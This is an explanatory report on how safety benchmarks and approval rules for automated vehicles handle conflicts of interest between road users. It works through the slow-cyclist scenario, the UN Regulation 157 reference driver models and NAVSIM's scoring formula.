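# Safety benchmarks for automated vehicles in situations where road users' interests conflict

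## What does it mean for interests to conflict in traffic?

An automated vehicle (AV) uses software to do all or part of the driving. Regulators, manufacturers and researchers judge that software partly by benchmarks. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of scenarios, a scoring rule and a standard of comparison. Each scenario specifies the road layout, the starting positions and speeds, and how other road users behave. The scoring rule converts the AV's behaviour into a number, or into a pass or a fail. The standard of comparison is needed because a score alone does not show whether the driving was good.

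The cut-in, a common situation in vehicle testing, is a simple example. Another car moves into the AV's lane a short way ahead, and the scenario fixes both speeds and the gap. The score might be whether the cars touch, or the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) during the manoeuvre. TTC is the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. If an AV travelling at 30 km/h is 35 metres behind a cyclist travelling at 5 km/h, it closes the gap by about 7 metres a second, so the TTC is five seconds. The standard might be a reference driver model, which is a mathematical model of a capable human driver facing the same cut-in; the United Nations' guidelines contain such models. It might instead be a reference answer, which is the manoeuvre, or range of manoeuvres, that the test counts as right.

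Vehicles differ in how much of the driving their software does. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 to Level 5. Below Level 3, a human supervises throughout. From Level 3 upwards, the system performs the complete driving task. At Level 3, the user must still be ready to take over on request, according to *SAE updates its levels of driving automation*, a trade-press summary in Inside Autonomous Vehicles. At Levels 4 and 5, nobody has to be ready to take over.

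The planner is the part of the software that chooses the trajectory, meaning the path and speed profile that the vehicle follows over some seconds. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, use an established design. Their planner strings short ready-made movements together into possible paths, searches for the path with the lowest cost, and passes it to a controller that works out steering and acceleration. The cost is a weighted sum:

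cost = w1 × length + w2 × lack of smoothness + w3 × closeness to obstacles + w4 × breach of traffic rules

Engineers set the four weights. The vehicle will cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist only if w4 is small enough. When following a traffic rule would delay the passenger, a planner of this type therefore always produces an answer, which the engineers determined when they set the weights, perhaps without realizing it.

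### Two meanings of "conflict"

Traffic engineers have long used "conflict" in a physical sense. In 1977 Amundsen and Hydén defined a traffic conflict as a situation in which road users come so close, in space and time, that they will collide unless somebody changes speed or direction. The Traffic Conflict Technique, a method for observing roads, grades encounters between road users by severity, from undisturbed passages to accidents. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the robotaxi company Waymo use the word in the same tradition in *Framework for a conflict typology including contributing factors*. They sort conflicts, some of which may end in a collision, by features that affect how avoidable and how severe they are.

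Markkula, Madigan and colleagues (2020) widened the idea in *Defining interactions* because much of what happens between road users never reaches a collision course. For example, a pedestrian slows at the kerb and a driver brakes early, so the danger they both foresaw does not arise. They define a "space-sharing conflict" as an observable situation from which one can reasonably infer that at least two road users intend "to occupy the same region of space at the same time" before long. This report uses the shorter term "space conflict".

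Whether a space conflict exists depends on the observer, and Markkula and colleagues defend this part of the definition. When a driver sees a pedestrian walking towards the road with eyes on a phone, the space conflict is obvious to the driver but doesn't exist for the pedestrian, who has not seen the car. A bystander who thinks the pedestrian may have noticed the car would call it a potential conflict. Road users have to act on what they can see and guess, so a concept that reflects their limited information describes their behaviour better than a calculation of paths alone. A space conflict ends for a given observer when that observer no longer thinks the two road users are heading for the same space at the same time.

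Interests conflict when no available manoeuvre is best for everyone affected, so every option leaves someone worse off than another option would. Interests are aligned when one available manoeuvre is at least as good as any other for each person affected. A table can be used to check this, with a column for each manoeuvre, a row for each person, and a mark on the best option in each row, including ties. If one column has a mark in every row, interests are aligned.

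In the cut-in two cars are heading for the same stretch of lane, so there is a space conflict. With only these two options, there is no conflict of interests:

| Person affected | AV brakes | AV keeps its speed |
|---|---|---|
| AV's passenger | Brief delay, no crash (best) | Crash |
| Driver cutting in | No crash (best) | Crash |

The reverse case comes from Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, who mention the AV that must decide whether to make a full stop at an empty junction. Nobody else is near, so nobody else can be heading for the same space. The interests still diverge:

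| Person affected | AV stops fully | AV slows and rolls through |
|---|---|---|
| AV's passenger | Loses a few seconds | Keeps them (best) |
| Lawmaker | Vehicle obeys the rule (best) | Vehicle breaks the rule |

The lawmaker is not on the road, but Suryana and colleagues deliberately count policymakers and society among the people whom driving decisions affect. A test that left them out would show no conflict at the junction, so the result of the check depends on who is in the table. In the cut-in, if another car is close behind the AV, hard braking may expose that car's driver to a rear-end crash that gentler braking or a swerve would have avoided. Adding a person or a further manoeuvre can therefore turn aligned interests into conflicting ones.

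In ordinary traffic the two kinds of conflict often occur together, which is probably why the same word is used for both. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) describes two vehicles that reach a narrowing road at the same moment. Both drivers want to go on and neither wants a crash, but one of them has to wait. Markkula and colleagues recount that game theorists model such encounters by treating a collision as very bad for both road users and the remaining outcomes as better for whoever gets through first. The narrowing road also shows that some options are indefensible even when interests conflict. If both drivers stop and stay there, neither is better off than if the other had gone first, and both have lost the chance to go first. A test can mark that outcome as wrong without favouring either driver.

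Rakow and colleagues define conflict as a situation in which no available option satisfies all the relevant goals or values. This is close to a conflict of interests, but it also covers a single agent torn between two values, whereas a conflict of interests always has identifiable people on different sides. Identifying those people is useful in a benchmark because its designers must then state who is disadvantaged by the manoeuvre they count as right.

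Road users' interests can conflict without a crash. Much of the writing on AV ethics has dealt with versions of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which every choice kills someone. At an empty junction, only a few seconds and a minor offence are at stake, but vehicles come to junctions every day.

### The cyclist on the no-passing road

One situation recurs throughout the work on such conflicts, largely because a group around Lucas Suryana at Delft University of Technology has used it repeatedly. An AV comes up behind a slow cyclist on a two-way road. It is not allowed to cross the double solid yellow lines into the opposite lane, but that lane is empty and the passenger is in a hurry. The AV can follow the cyclist or overtake.

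The case comes from a short online video of Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, a partially automated system that a human driver must supervise. According to *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026), the car stayed behind the cyclist for a long time although the other lane was visibly free. Suryana and colleagues also report in their 2025 study of trajectories that a human driver ahead of the Tesla overtook illegally.

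The rest of the scenario is stylised. The passenger's hurry comes from a description that Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) wrote for their expert interviews, reported in the preprint of *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*. In that description, the passenger has an important meeting and will reach the office on time, in 20 minutes, if the car keeps its present speed, which is twice the cyclist's. The speeds are also assumed. The trajectory study sets the cyclist's speed at 5 km/h, while *CARE-Drive* uses 13 km/h, an average from other research, because the real speed is unknown. The video therefore shows that the situation occurs, but it cannot show how often or exactly what was at stake for the people in it.

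Following the cyclist delays the passenger but keeps the vehicle out of the oncoming lane. At half the normal speed, every minute behind the cyclist adds 30 seconds to the journey, and at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, it adds 50 seconds. Overtaking avoids this delay but briefly exposes the passenger to whatever might appear in the oncoming lane.

The cyclist's interest is harder to define, and the Delft papers describe it somewhat differently. In the interview material, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the AV, which the AV can keep by staying behind. Elsewhere, the group treats long close following as a burden in itself. *CARE-Drive*, by Suryana and colleagues, cites experimental work in which cyclists felt more discomfort and risk when a vehicle followed them for about 20 seconds, and it sets the threshold for discomfort at 10 seconds. Overtaking ends that strain but brings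 the car alongside, which is dangerous if the gap is narrow. The cyclist may therefore gain or lose from either manoeuvre, depending on how closely the AV follows and how widely it passes.

If the AV stays behind the cyclist, drivers behind it lose time, and some may become frustrated enough to try to overtake both the AV and the cyclist. If the AV overtakes, these drivers have one fewer vehicle ahead of them, but they then face the same decision about the cyclist. They gain little from the AV following, beyond having a vehicle ahead that does not move suddenly into the other lane.

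The lawmaker benefits when the AV follows instead of overtaking, because the AV then keeps to the rule. Overtaking breaks the rule, and Suryana and colleagues' supervision framework models the lawmaker's loss as growing with the distance the vehicle strays over the line. The lawmaker also has an interest in the safety the rule protects. In the interview material, the lines are there for everyone's safety, including that of an oncoming driver who is not yet in view. The lawmaker gains nothing obvious from the breach, except perhaps a shorter queue on the road.

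The AV's third option is to overtake without leaving its lane, which would satisfy the passenger and the lawmaker but leave the cyclist little room. In *CARE-Drive*, the car is 1.8 metres wide and the lane is 3 metres wide, which leaves 1.2 metres for both the cyclist and the gap between cyclist and car. In the interview material of Suryana and colleagues, each of the three manoeuvres neglects one party: staying behind neglects the passenger, overtaking within the lane neglects the cyclist, and overtaking through the opposite lane neglects the lawmaker.

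Whether interests conflict also depends on where the road is, because traffic laws differ. One of the interviewed experts pointed out that British law permits drivers to overtake a cyclist riding below 10 mph (about 16 km/h), and both of the assumed cyclists are slower than that. Under such a rule, a wide, unhurried pass through the empty lane could suit the passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker, so their interests would align.

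Physical measures miss most of this conflict. While the AV closes in on the cyclist, there is a space conflict and TTC falls. Once the AV has slowed to the cyclist's speed and settled 10 metres behind, the two are no longer on a collision course and TTC has no finite value. But the passenger's delay, the cyclist's unease and the queue behind are just beginning, and they grow the longer the AV follows. Counting collisions does not help either, because with the opposite lane empty a careful AV can follow or overtake without hitting anyone. Suryana and colleagues argue in *CARE-Drive* that outcome measures such as collision rate provide little information where several safe trajectories exist and people have reasons to prefer one over another.

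### The claim about current tests

Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) say in *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios* that standard safety-critical tests do not contain situations like this one. Their examples, taken from the UN guidelines, are the cut-in, the cut-out (in which the car ahead leaves the lane and may uncover an obstacle) and the braking of a lead vehicle. They call these situations "ethically straightforward, since all parties benefit from the AV's behaviour". The same wording appears in the 2025 preprint, and Suryana's dissertation (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, keeps the distinction between ethically straightforward and ethically ambiguous situations.

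If the claim is right, it explains why comparing an AV with a capable human driver works so well in these tests. Where interests are aligned, the driver who avoids more collisions is better for everybody, so there is no need to decide whose interests count for more. In the cyclist case, though, an AV could beat a human driver on journey time by passing the cyclist more closely, and whether it had driven better would depend on how the shorter journey was weighed against the cyclist's interests.

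The evidence from Suryana and colleagues does not fully support their claim. They name three kinds of scenario but do not survey the tests in use, and the cut-in with a car close behind suggests what a counterexample might look like. Their claim is also about official guidelines, while research benchmarks that score progress, comfort and rule-keeping side by side may already trade one person's interest against another's, even if their designers don't describe it that way. The following sections test the claim, starting with the official approval tests.

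## What do official approval tests measure?

UN Regulation 157 is the first global regulation for approving automated driving systems. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which drive within a motorway lane at Level 3. Its three scenarios are the cut-in, the cut-out and the braking lead vehicle. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the UN treaty record.

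*UN Regulation No 157* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, restricts these systems to roads where the law prohibits pedestrians and cyclists, and originally limited them to 60 km/h. An amendment summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. The amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), took effect in January 2023 and was published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum writes these rules. Because cyclists may not use these roads, a Regulation 157 test cannot include the slow cyclist on the no-passing road.

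### How a reference driver sorts crashes

Regulators cannot wait for crash statistics before approving a vehicle. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, cite an estimate that an automated vehicle would have to be driven 6.62 billion test kilometres to show that it is about twice as safe as human-driven vehicles, based on German figures for fatal accidents. It is much quicker to simulate dangerous situations and compare the automated vehicle with a reference driver model.

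In the procedure Wang and colleagues describe, engineers first use traffic data to find the reasonably foreseeable speeds, gaps and movements on a given type of road. They then simulate the reference driver in many combinations of these values and note which end in a collision. Finally, they put the AV through the same combinations. If the reference driver avoids a crash, that crash counts as preventable and the AV must avoid it too. If the reference driver crashes, the crash counts as unpreventable, and the AV can only be expected to make it less severe.

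The standard behind this procedure is what "a competent and careful human driver" could achieve. Regulation 157 describes two models of such a driver. They are less binding than a pass mark, because the regulation states only that "guidance can be taken" from them, as Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025) point out in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*.

### The threshold model

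The older model came from Japanese experts, who had trained drivers perform emergency braking to find some of its values. It works with fixed thresholds. In a cut-in, it goes through these steps:

1. The other car can move up to 0.375 m to either side of the centre of its own lane without any response. This is the "wandering zone", which allows for the way people normally drift within a lane.
2. When the other car leaves the zone, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, which makes 1.15 seconds in all.
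3. The model then brakes only if the TTC, measured along the road, is below 2 seconds. Otherwise it waits.
4. The braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 7.6 m/s² and stays there. This is emergency braking, and the model never steers.

Suppose the other car is 16 metres ahead of the model's car when it leaves the wandering zone, and the model's car is closing in at 8 metres a second. The other car keeps a constant speed.

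| Stage | Calculation | Gap used | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and delay | 8 × 1.15 | 9.20 m | 6.80 m |
| Braking builds up; closing speed falls to 5.72 m/s | 8 × 0.6 − (7.6 × 0.6²) / 6 | 4.34 m | 2.46 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 5.72² / (2 × 7.6) | 2.15 m | 0.30 m |

At the end of the delay the TTC is 0.85 seconds, well below the threshold, so the model brakes at once. It avoids contact by about 0.3 metres, so the crash counts as preventable. If the gap had been 15 metres, the model would have hit the other car at a relative speed of about 12 km/h, and the crash would have counted as unpreventable. An AV that started to brake after half a second would need a gap of only 10.5 metres, so it could do better than the model just by reacting faster.

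The 2-second threshold matters when the initial gap is larger. With a gap of 30 metres, 20.8 metres remain after the delay and the TTC is 2.6 seconds. The model keeps the same speed until the gap is 16 metres, then brakes as hard as before and ends up 9.5 metres away. A more considerate driver would have slowed down earlier. But the comparison with the AV only records whether the cars touch, so gaps of 0.3 metres and 9.5 metres count as equally good results, as do gentle and harsh braking.

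### The fuzzy model

In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) objected mainly that the models then in the regulation either did nothing or braked fully, with no gentle response in between. A defensive driver slows down comfortably beforehand and so avoids the emergency. Mattas and colleagues proposed a model based on fuzzy logic, which treats danger as a matter of degree.

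The fuzzy model first predicts whether the other car's sideways movement will bring it into the AV's path, and then whether the distance along the road is unsafe. If both checks indicate a risk, it calculates two values between 0 and 1. The proactive value rises when the car is no longer being driven defensively, and the critical value rises when an accident is imminent. While the critical value is zero, the braking is proportional to the proactive value:

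deceleration = proactive value × 4 m/s²

A proactive value of 0.25 gives mild braking of 1 m/s², and a value of 1 gives 4 m/s², the upper end of the model's comfortable range. When the critical value is above zero, braking can reach 6 m/s².

Mattas and colleagues compared four models and found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. The fuzzy model also classified real traffic best, and regulators added it to Regulation 157. The model sets a stricter standard for automated vehicles because every crash that an anticipating driver could have avoided now counts as preventable.

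### How the models compare with real drivers

Mattas and colleagues used traffic data from drone footage of everyday motorway driving. Olleja and colleagues objected that these data could not show how the models behave in emergencies, which is what the regulation uses them for. They instead selected 38 near-crash cut-ins from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. In all 38, the driver was attentive and braked instead of swerving.

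The researchers reconstructed the movements of both cars, mostly by marking the other car in the video. Next, they removed the human driver's reaction by having the simulated car keep its speed from the moment the driver had begun to slow down. Without any reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash. Each model then controlled the simulated car in turn, while the other car repeated its original movements.

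| Outcome in 38 events | Threshold model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human driver | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, without a crash | 24 | 10 |
| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, without a crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference in timing | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

At the closing speed in the worked example, half a second amounts to four metres, and the model had only 0.3 metres to spare. The threshold model's three crashes all happened when the other car moved sideways quickly. The model uses the other car's position but not its sideways speed, so it takes 1.15 seconds to respond to both a sudden swerve and a slow drift.

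The fuzzy model avoided every crash, but in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver. In one event it braked for a car still two lanes away. Mattas and colleagues had themselves found that the model often reacted to cars that never crossed the lane marking. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the threshold model is neither competent nor careful, and that the fuzzy model may be too careful.

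The comparison somewhat favors the human drivers. A near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided a crash, so selecting near-crashes guaranteed the humans a perfect record that neither model could have beaten. The sample is also small, and two thirds of the drivers were under 35. These limitations weaken the inference from three crashes to a general crash rate, but they do not explain why a model of a competent driver brakes later than most of these ordinary drivers did, or why two models of the same ideal driver differ so much.

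"Competent and careful" therefore does not identify one way of driving. Wang and colleagues note that a careless reference driver leads to a risky AV, while an overly careful one leads to an AV that makes little progress. Olleja and colleagues add that an AV which reacted as early as the fuzzy model might annoy its users and endanger the traffic around it, because other drivers would not expect it to brake. Although an AV doesn't have to copy the model's braking and may also avoid the crash by steering, the choice of model still affects people differently. A late-braking standard allows more danger for the people in the two cars, and an early-braking one encourages needless slowing, which is worse for the passenger and the driver behind.

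### The rules in late 2026

Newer rules cover far more kinds of driving than Regulation 157, but they depend less on fixed tests. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted common rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and a Global Technical Regulation, under a separate agreement that includes the United States.

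Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do so, the regulation will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The official guidance on interpreting the rules is also unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as its possible adoption date.

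The new rules centre on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer writes it and the authorities examine it, with further tests if they want them. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global regulation, lists some of the requirements for driving behaviour. The AV must not cause a collision, must respond to relevant objects and events, and must try to reduce the severity of a collision that it cannot avoid. None of these requirements sets a numerical threshold. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations Regulation* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management,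 the safety case and monitoring in use. Regulation 185 is not a benchmark, because it has neither a fixed set of scenarios nor a scoring rule.

The competent and careful driver remains the standard of comparison, as the law firm Shoosmiths explains in *UN automated driving regulation*. Manufacturers largely have to work out what that driver would do. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, either by using a reference driver or by describing the behaviour they expect (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The results of Olleja and colleagues make this flexibility understandable, but it also means that two manufacturers could meet the same standard with different ideas of good driving.

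The European Union already regulates fully automated vehicles under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which has a consolidated version dated 24 March 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Its recitals call for proof that the system is free of unreasonable risk to both "vehicle occupants and other road users". Unlike Regulation 185, it lists tests. The track tests cover lane keeping, lane changing and collision avoidance, and the public-road tests cover how the system responds to road layouts and national traffic rules.

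The EU's requirements go further than its tests. A draft reprinted in *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) already required the vehicle to manage "all normal driving situations reasonably expected" where it operates. The draft rules also required anticipation, but the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) complained that the assessment did not explicitly cover it. Manufacturers may therefore have to provide behaviour that no specific test checks.

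In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. The principles must be designed to make AVs at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall. The Act sets this standard but doesn't specify test scenarios or scores. In 2025 ministers were still collecting evidence on what the statement should contain, and planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

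In the joint report that preceded the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales discussed three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and a driver better than the average human. They also discussed whether risk is distributed fairly, which none of the three standards addresses. An AV could be safer on average than a careful driver and still shift some of the remaining risk from its passengers to cyclists.

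### Yielding, courtesy, delay and rule-breaking

Where the law sets priority, yielding is part of complying with traffic rules, which the UN rules require and the EU regulation tests on the road. Where the law does not set priority, as when two vehicles reach a narrowing road together, neither the UN requirements nor the EU's list of tests defines the correct behaviour. They do not define it for courtesy either, and whether an AV ever lets other vehicles in, such as a bus pulling out, does not affect its result in a collision test.

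The UN rules do cover delay to other road users. Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of Regulation 185 concerns "unreasonable disruption" of traffic, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises guidance on it that Britain proposed in April 2026. Under the proposal, the AV may join from an on-ramp, slow down for traffic lights and wait to turn across traffic, even though other drivers then have to adjust their speed. "Unreasonable" thus implies a trade-off between the AV's progress and everyone else's.

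The proposal does not specify how many seconds or vehicles would make a disruption unreasonable. An AV that slows down behind a cyclist is surely interacting normally, but after several minutes the drivers queuing behind it might disagree, and the guidance gives an assessor no way to decide. The provision also concerns disruption to traffic, so delay to the AV's own passenger might not count.

Official approval tests cover rule-breaking least. The EU's road test assesses how a vehicle responds to national traffic rules, but not when breaking one might be justified. Further guidance proposals, collected by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), deal with instructions from road-safety agents, such as an order to pull over, give way or avoid a certain road. In those cases a person with authority has already decided what the vehicle should do, but no such person is present when an AV could cross a solid line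 to pass a cyclist.

The British Act is slightly more flexible, because it counts an AV as driving legally if the risk of a traffic infraction is acceptably low. But this tolerance concerns only the number of infractions, so crossing the line once to give a cyclist more space would count the same as crossing it once to save the passenger ten seconds.

### Roadmanship and drivership

Some researchers want a broader standard of good driving. In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, proposed "roadmanship", roughly the ability to drive without creating hazards and to respond well to hazards that others create. Researchers at Waymo introduced the related term "drivership" in 2025 for what people expect of a good driver, human or automated. Roadmanship would cover the AV that brakes for no reason in front of a vehicle following closely, even if they don't collide. But it would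 not cover an AV that holds up a queue for ten minutes without creating a hazard.

Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, include roadmanship among ten qualities of a careful and competent driver, together with patience, communication and coordination. They give the example of an AV that parks across two spaces. It hits nothing, so a collision measure finds no fault with it, but nobody would call it competent. (The driver who wanted the second space would have a complaint as well, which makes this a small conflict of interests.)

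Reddy and colleagues' framework is a grid in which each row is a skill, such as responding to bystanders who direct traffic after a crash, each column is one of the ten qualities, and each cell contains the measures to use. For roadmanship and caution, however, they suggest measures such as post-encroachment time, the interval between one road user leaving a piece of road and another reaching it, which again measures how close the two came to colliding. The pass marks are supposed to come from data on "optimal driving", but someone would first have to decide for whom the driving was optimal. They leave demonstrating the framework to future work.

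The Dutch research organisation TNO has a method that comes closer to testing how vehicles handle conflicting interests. TNO's *Competent Human Drivers Models for Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists fairness, politeness, comfort, short travel times and traffic flow among the things that people expect of drivers in a given place. TNO turns these expectations into mathematical conditions, ranks them by local preference and checks a driver against them. Approval tests lack this ranking, which determines what takes priority when two expectations conflict. But the source is a two-page flyer without results, and it advertises a method that developers can use but no regulator requires.

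### Do approval tests assume aligned interests?

The claim by Suryana and colleagues is largely right for Regulation 157. Its scenarios involve motor vehicles on roads without cyclists or pedestrians. The comparison with the reference driver measures only whether a collision was preventable, and everyone in the two cars wants to avoid that collision.

The exception is a cut-in with another car close behind. In the worked example, emergency braking cuts the model's speed by 8 metres per second. If a driver behind it was going at the same speed and brakes just as hard but 1.15 seconds later, the gap between them shrinks by 8 × 1.15, or 9.2 metres. Anyone following more closely than that will hit the car in front, and a driver who takes two seconds to react will hit it from up to 16 metres away. When a cut-out reveals a stationary obstacle, a car doing 100 km/h has to stop completely, and the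 follower needs a gap of 32 metres even with the 1.15-second delay.

The three scenarios therefore already allow a trade-off between the interests of the AV's passenger and those of the driver behind, but comparing the AV with the reference driver does not reveal it. The replay by Olleja and colleagues has the same limit, since they reconstructed only two cars per event. Earlier and gentler braking would often suit all three drivers, which is a good argument for the fuzzy model when the other car does cut in. But when the other car is only drifting, this braking slows the passenger and the driver behind unnecessarily.

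The EU regulation takes account of the drawbacks of braking. One of its tests requires the AV not to brake hard for a "passable object", something it can safely drive over. Lane changes raise the issue more directly, because an AV that moves in front of an approaching car may force its driver to slow down. Any pass mark for that manoeuvre has to limit how hard the AV may make another driver brake for the sake of its own progress. So the claim is too strong if it covers every approval test.

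In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed that Regulation 185 include animals in its definition of other road users. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs, the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts asked whether AVs would then have to respond to insects, and the meeting postponed the question. Under the wider definition, AVs might also have to brake hard to protect animals, but the rules would still not settle how much danger to the driver behind is justified.

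## How do research benchmarks trade one road user against another?

Approval tests mostly check whether an AV avoids the crashes that a good driver would avoid. Research benchmarks also measure how far the AV gets, how smoothly it drives and whether it follows the traffic rules, and combine the results into one score. Their designers therefore have to decide how much progress makes up for a near miss, which can mean weighing a passenger's progress against a pedestrian's safety.

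### What NAVSIM counts

NAVSIM is a widely used benchmark built on about 120 hours of recorded city driving from nuPlan, an older dataset and simulator. The planner receives camera images and the car's recent motion, and proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds. A simulation then moves the car along it. The first version, introduced in *NAVSIM* (2024), uses this formula, in which every term lies between 0 and 1:

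score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

The formula closely resembles nuPlan's own score for simulated driving, according to Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, so most of what follows applies to nuPlan too. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version, which has an extended score:

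score = no at-fault collision × staying on the road × driving direction × traffic lights × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × lane keeping + 2 × history comfort + 2 × extended comfort) / 16

Researchers still use both versions, for example in *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), from November. NAVSIM's designers did not sort the terms by the people they serve, but it is easy to do:

| Term | Requirement for full marks | Who benefits |
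|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | AV causes no crash | Passenger and anyone the AV might hit |
| Staying on the road | No corner of the car leaves the drivable area | Pedestrians, lawmaker |
| Driving direction | AV does not drive against the traffic | Passenger, oncoming drivers, lawmaker |
| Traffic lights | AV does not run a red light | Passenger, crossing traffic, lawmaker |
| Progress | AV gets as far as a reference planner | Passenger |
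| TTC | AV stays more than 0.9 seconds from a collision | Passenger and people ahead |
| Lane keeping | AV is never over 0.5 m off-centre for more than 2 seconds | Lawmaker, drivers in the next lane |
| Comfort (all versions) | AV's motion and plans are smooth | Passenger |

In the extended score, nine of the sixteen points in the average go to progress and comfort, which benefit only the passenger. No term is solely for the benefit of people outside the car. The factors that multiply the average do protect them, because hitting a pedestrian reduces the whole score to zero however much progress the car makes, but the score gives no weight to their time or peace of mind.

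The weights also set how much danger counts relative to delay. In the first version, an AV that makes full progress but comes within 0.9 seconds of a collision scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 12, or 0.58. An AV that makes no progress but keeps its distance gets the same score, (0 + 5 + 2) / 12. A near miss therefore lowers the score as much as standing still for four seconds. The weights come from the 2023 nuPlan challenge and from PDM-Closed, the planner that won it, rather than from a study of what road users want.

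### Fault, comfort and rule-breaking

NAVSIM counts only at-fault collisions. Dauner and colleagues define the AV as at fault if its front hits anything, if it hits something stationary, or if its side is involved in a collision while it is in a junction or across several lanes. Collisions where a car hits the AV from behind do not count, and the time-to-collision (TTC) term also excludes road users behind the AV.

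This makes sense in the first version, where the other cars replay their recorded movements and cannot brake for the AV. In the second version, the other cars respond to the AV, but the definition of fault is the same. An AV that brakes hard in front of a close follower therefore loses no points for endangering that driver, although it may lose comfort points if it brakes roughly enough.

Comfort means the passenger's comfort. The first version compares the AV's acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with fixed limits, which *iPad* (2025) gives as 4.89 m/s² for sideways acceleration and 8.37 m/s³ for jerk. These limits are so lenient that every planner in the original NAVSIM results scored at least 99.8%. A car can pass very close to a cyclist at a steady speed and still get full marks for comfort. HUGSIM, a related benchmark, uses the more explicit name "Ego Comfort",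 as *Latent-WAM* (2026) reports. "Ego" is the field's word for the vehicle under test.

Even the passenger's comfort counts for less than progress. On Cao and colleagues' leaderboard from March 2026, PDM-Closed ranks first with 56.6 out of 100, although it passed the extended comfort test in only 36% of the original scenes and 30% of the synthetic follow-up scenes. PDM-Closed always gets full marks for progress because it is also the reference planner for measuring progress.

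The second version does not penalise the AV for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording also broke in the same scene. *DriveWLA* (2026) explains that when the human scores zero on any measure except extended comfort, the AV's score on that measure becomes one. Cao and colleagues added this filter so that an AV could, for instance, briefly enter the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

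On the no-passing road, the filter would settle the conflict between passenger and lawmaker according to what the recorded driver happened to do. An AV that crossed the solid line might lose no points if that driver had crossed it too, but it would lose points if the driver had stayed behind the cyclist. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may hide real failures, since human driving is not always a good standard for safety.

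### Squeezing past a pedestrian

The following example uses invented numbers. A van blocks the pavement, and a pedestrian steps into the street to walk round it. An AV approaches at 5 metres a second (18 km/h). It can brake gently and stop after 8 metres, which gives her room to finish walking round the van. Or it can drive on, covering 20 metres in four seconds and passing 40 centimetres from her, so that she has to press herself against the van, loses three seconds and is frightened.

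The AV's course runs past the pedestrian and not into her, so TTC is no problem however narrow the gap. The first version of NAVSIM produces these scores:

| | AV stops | AV squeezes past |
|---|---|---|
| No collision; stays on the road | 1 | 1 |
| Progress | 8 / 20 = 0.4 | 20 / 20 = 1 |
| TTC | 1 | 1 |
| Comfort | 1 | 1 |
| **Score** | (2 + 5 + 2) / 12 = **0.75** | (5 + 5 + 2) / 12 = **1.00** |
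| Pedestrian's lost time (not scored) | None | 3 seconds |

The AV gains a quarter of the maximum score by not stopping. The extended formula reduces this gain to 0.19. The simulation does not include the pedestrian's three-second delay, because both versions of NAVSIM replay pedestrians' recorded movements.

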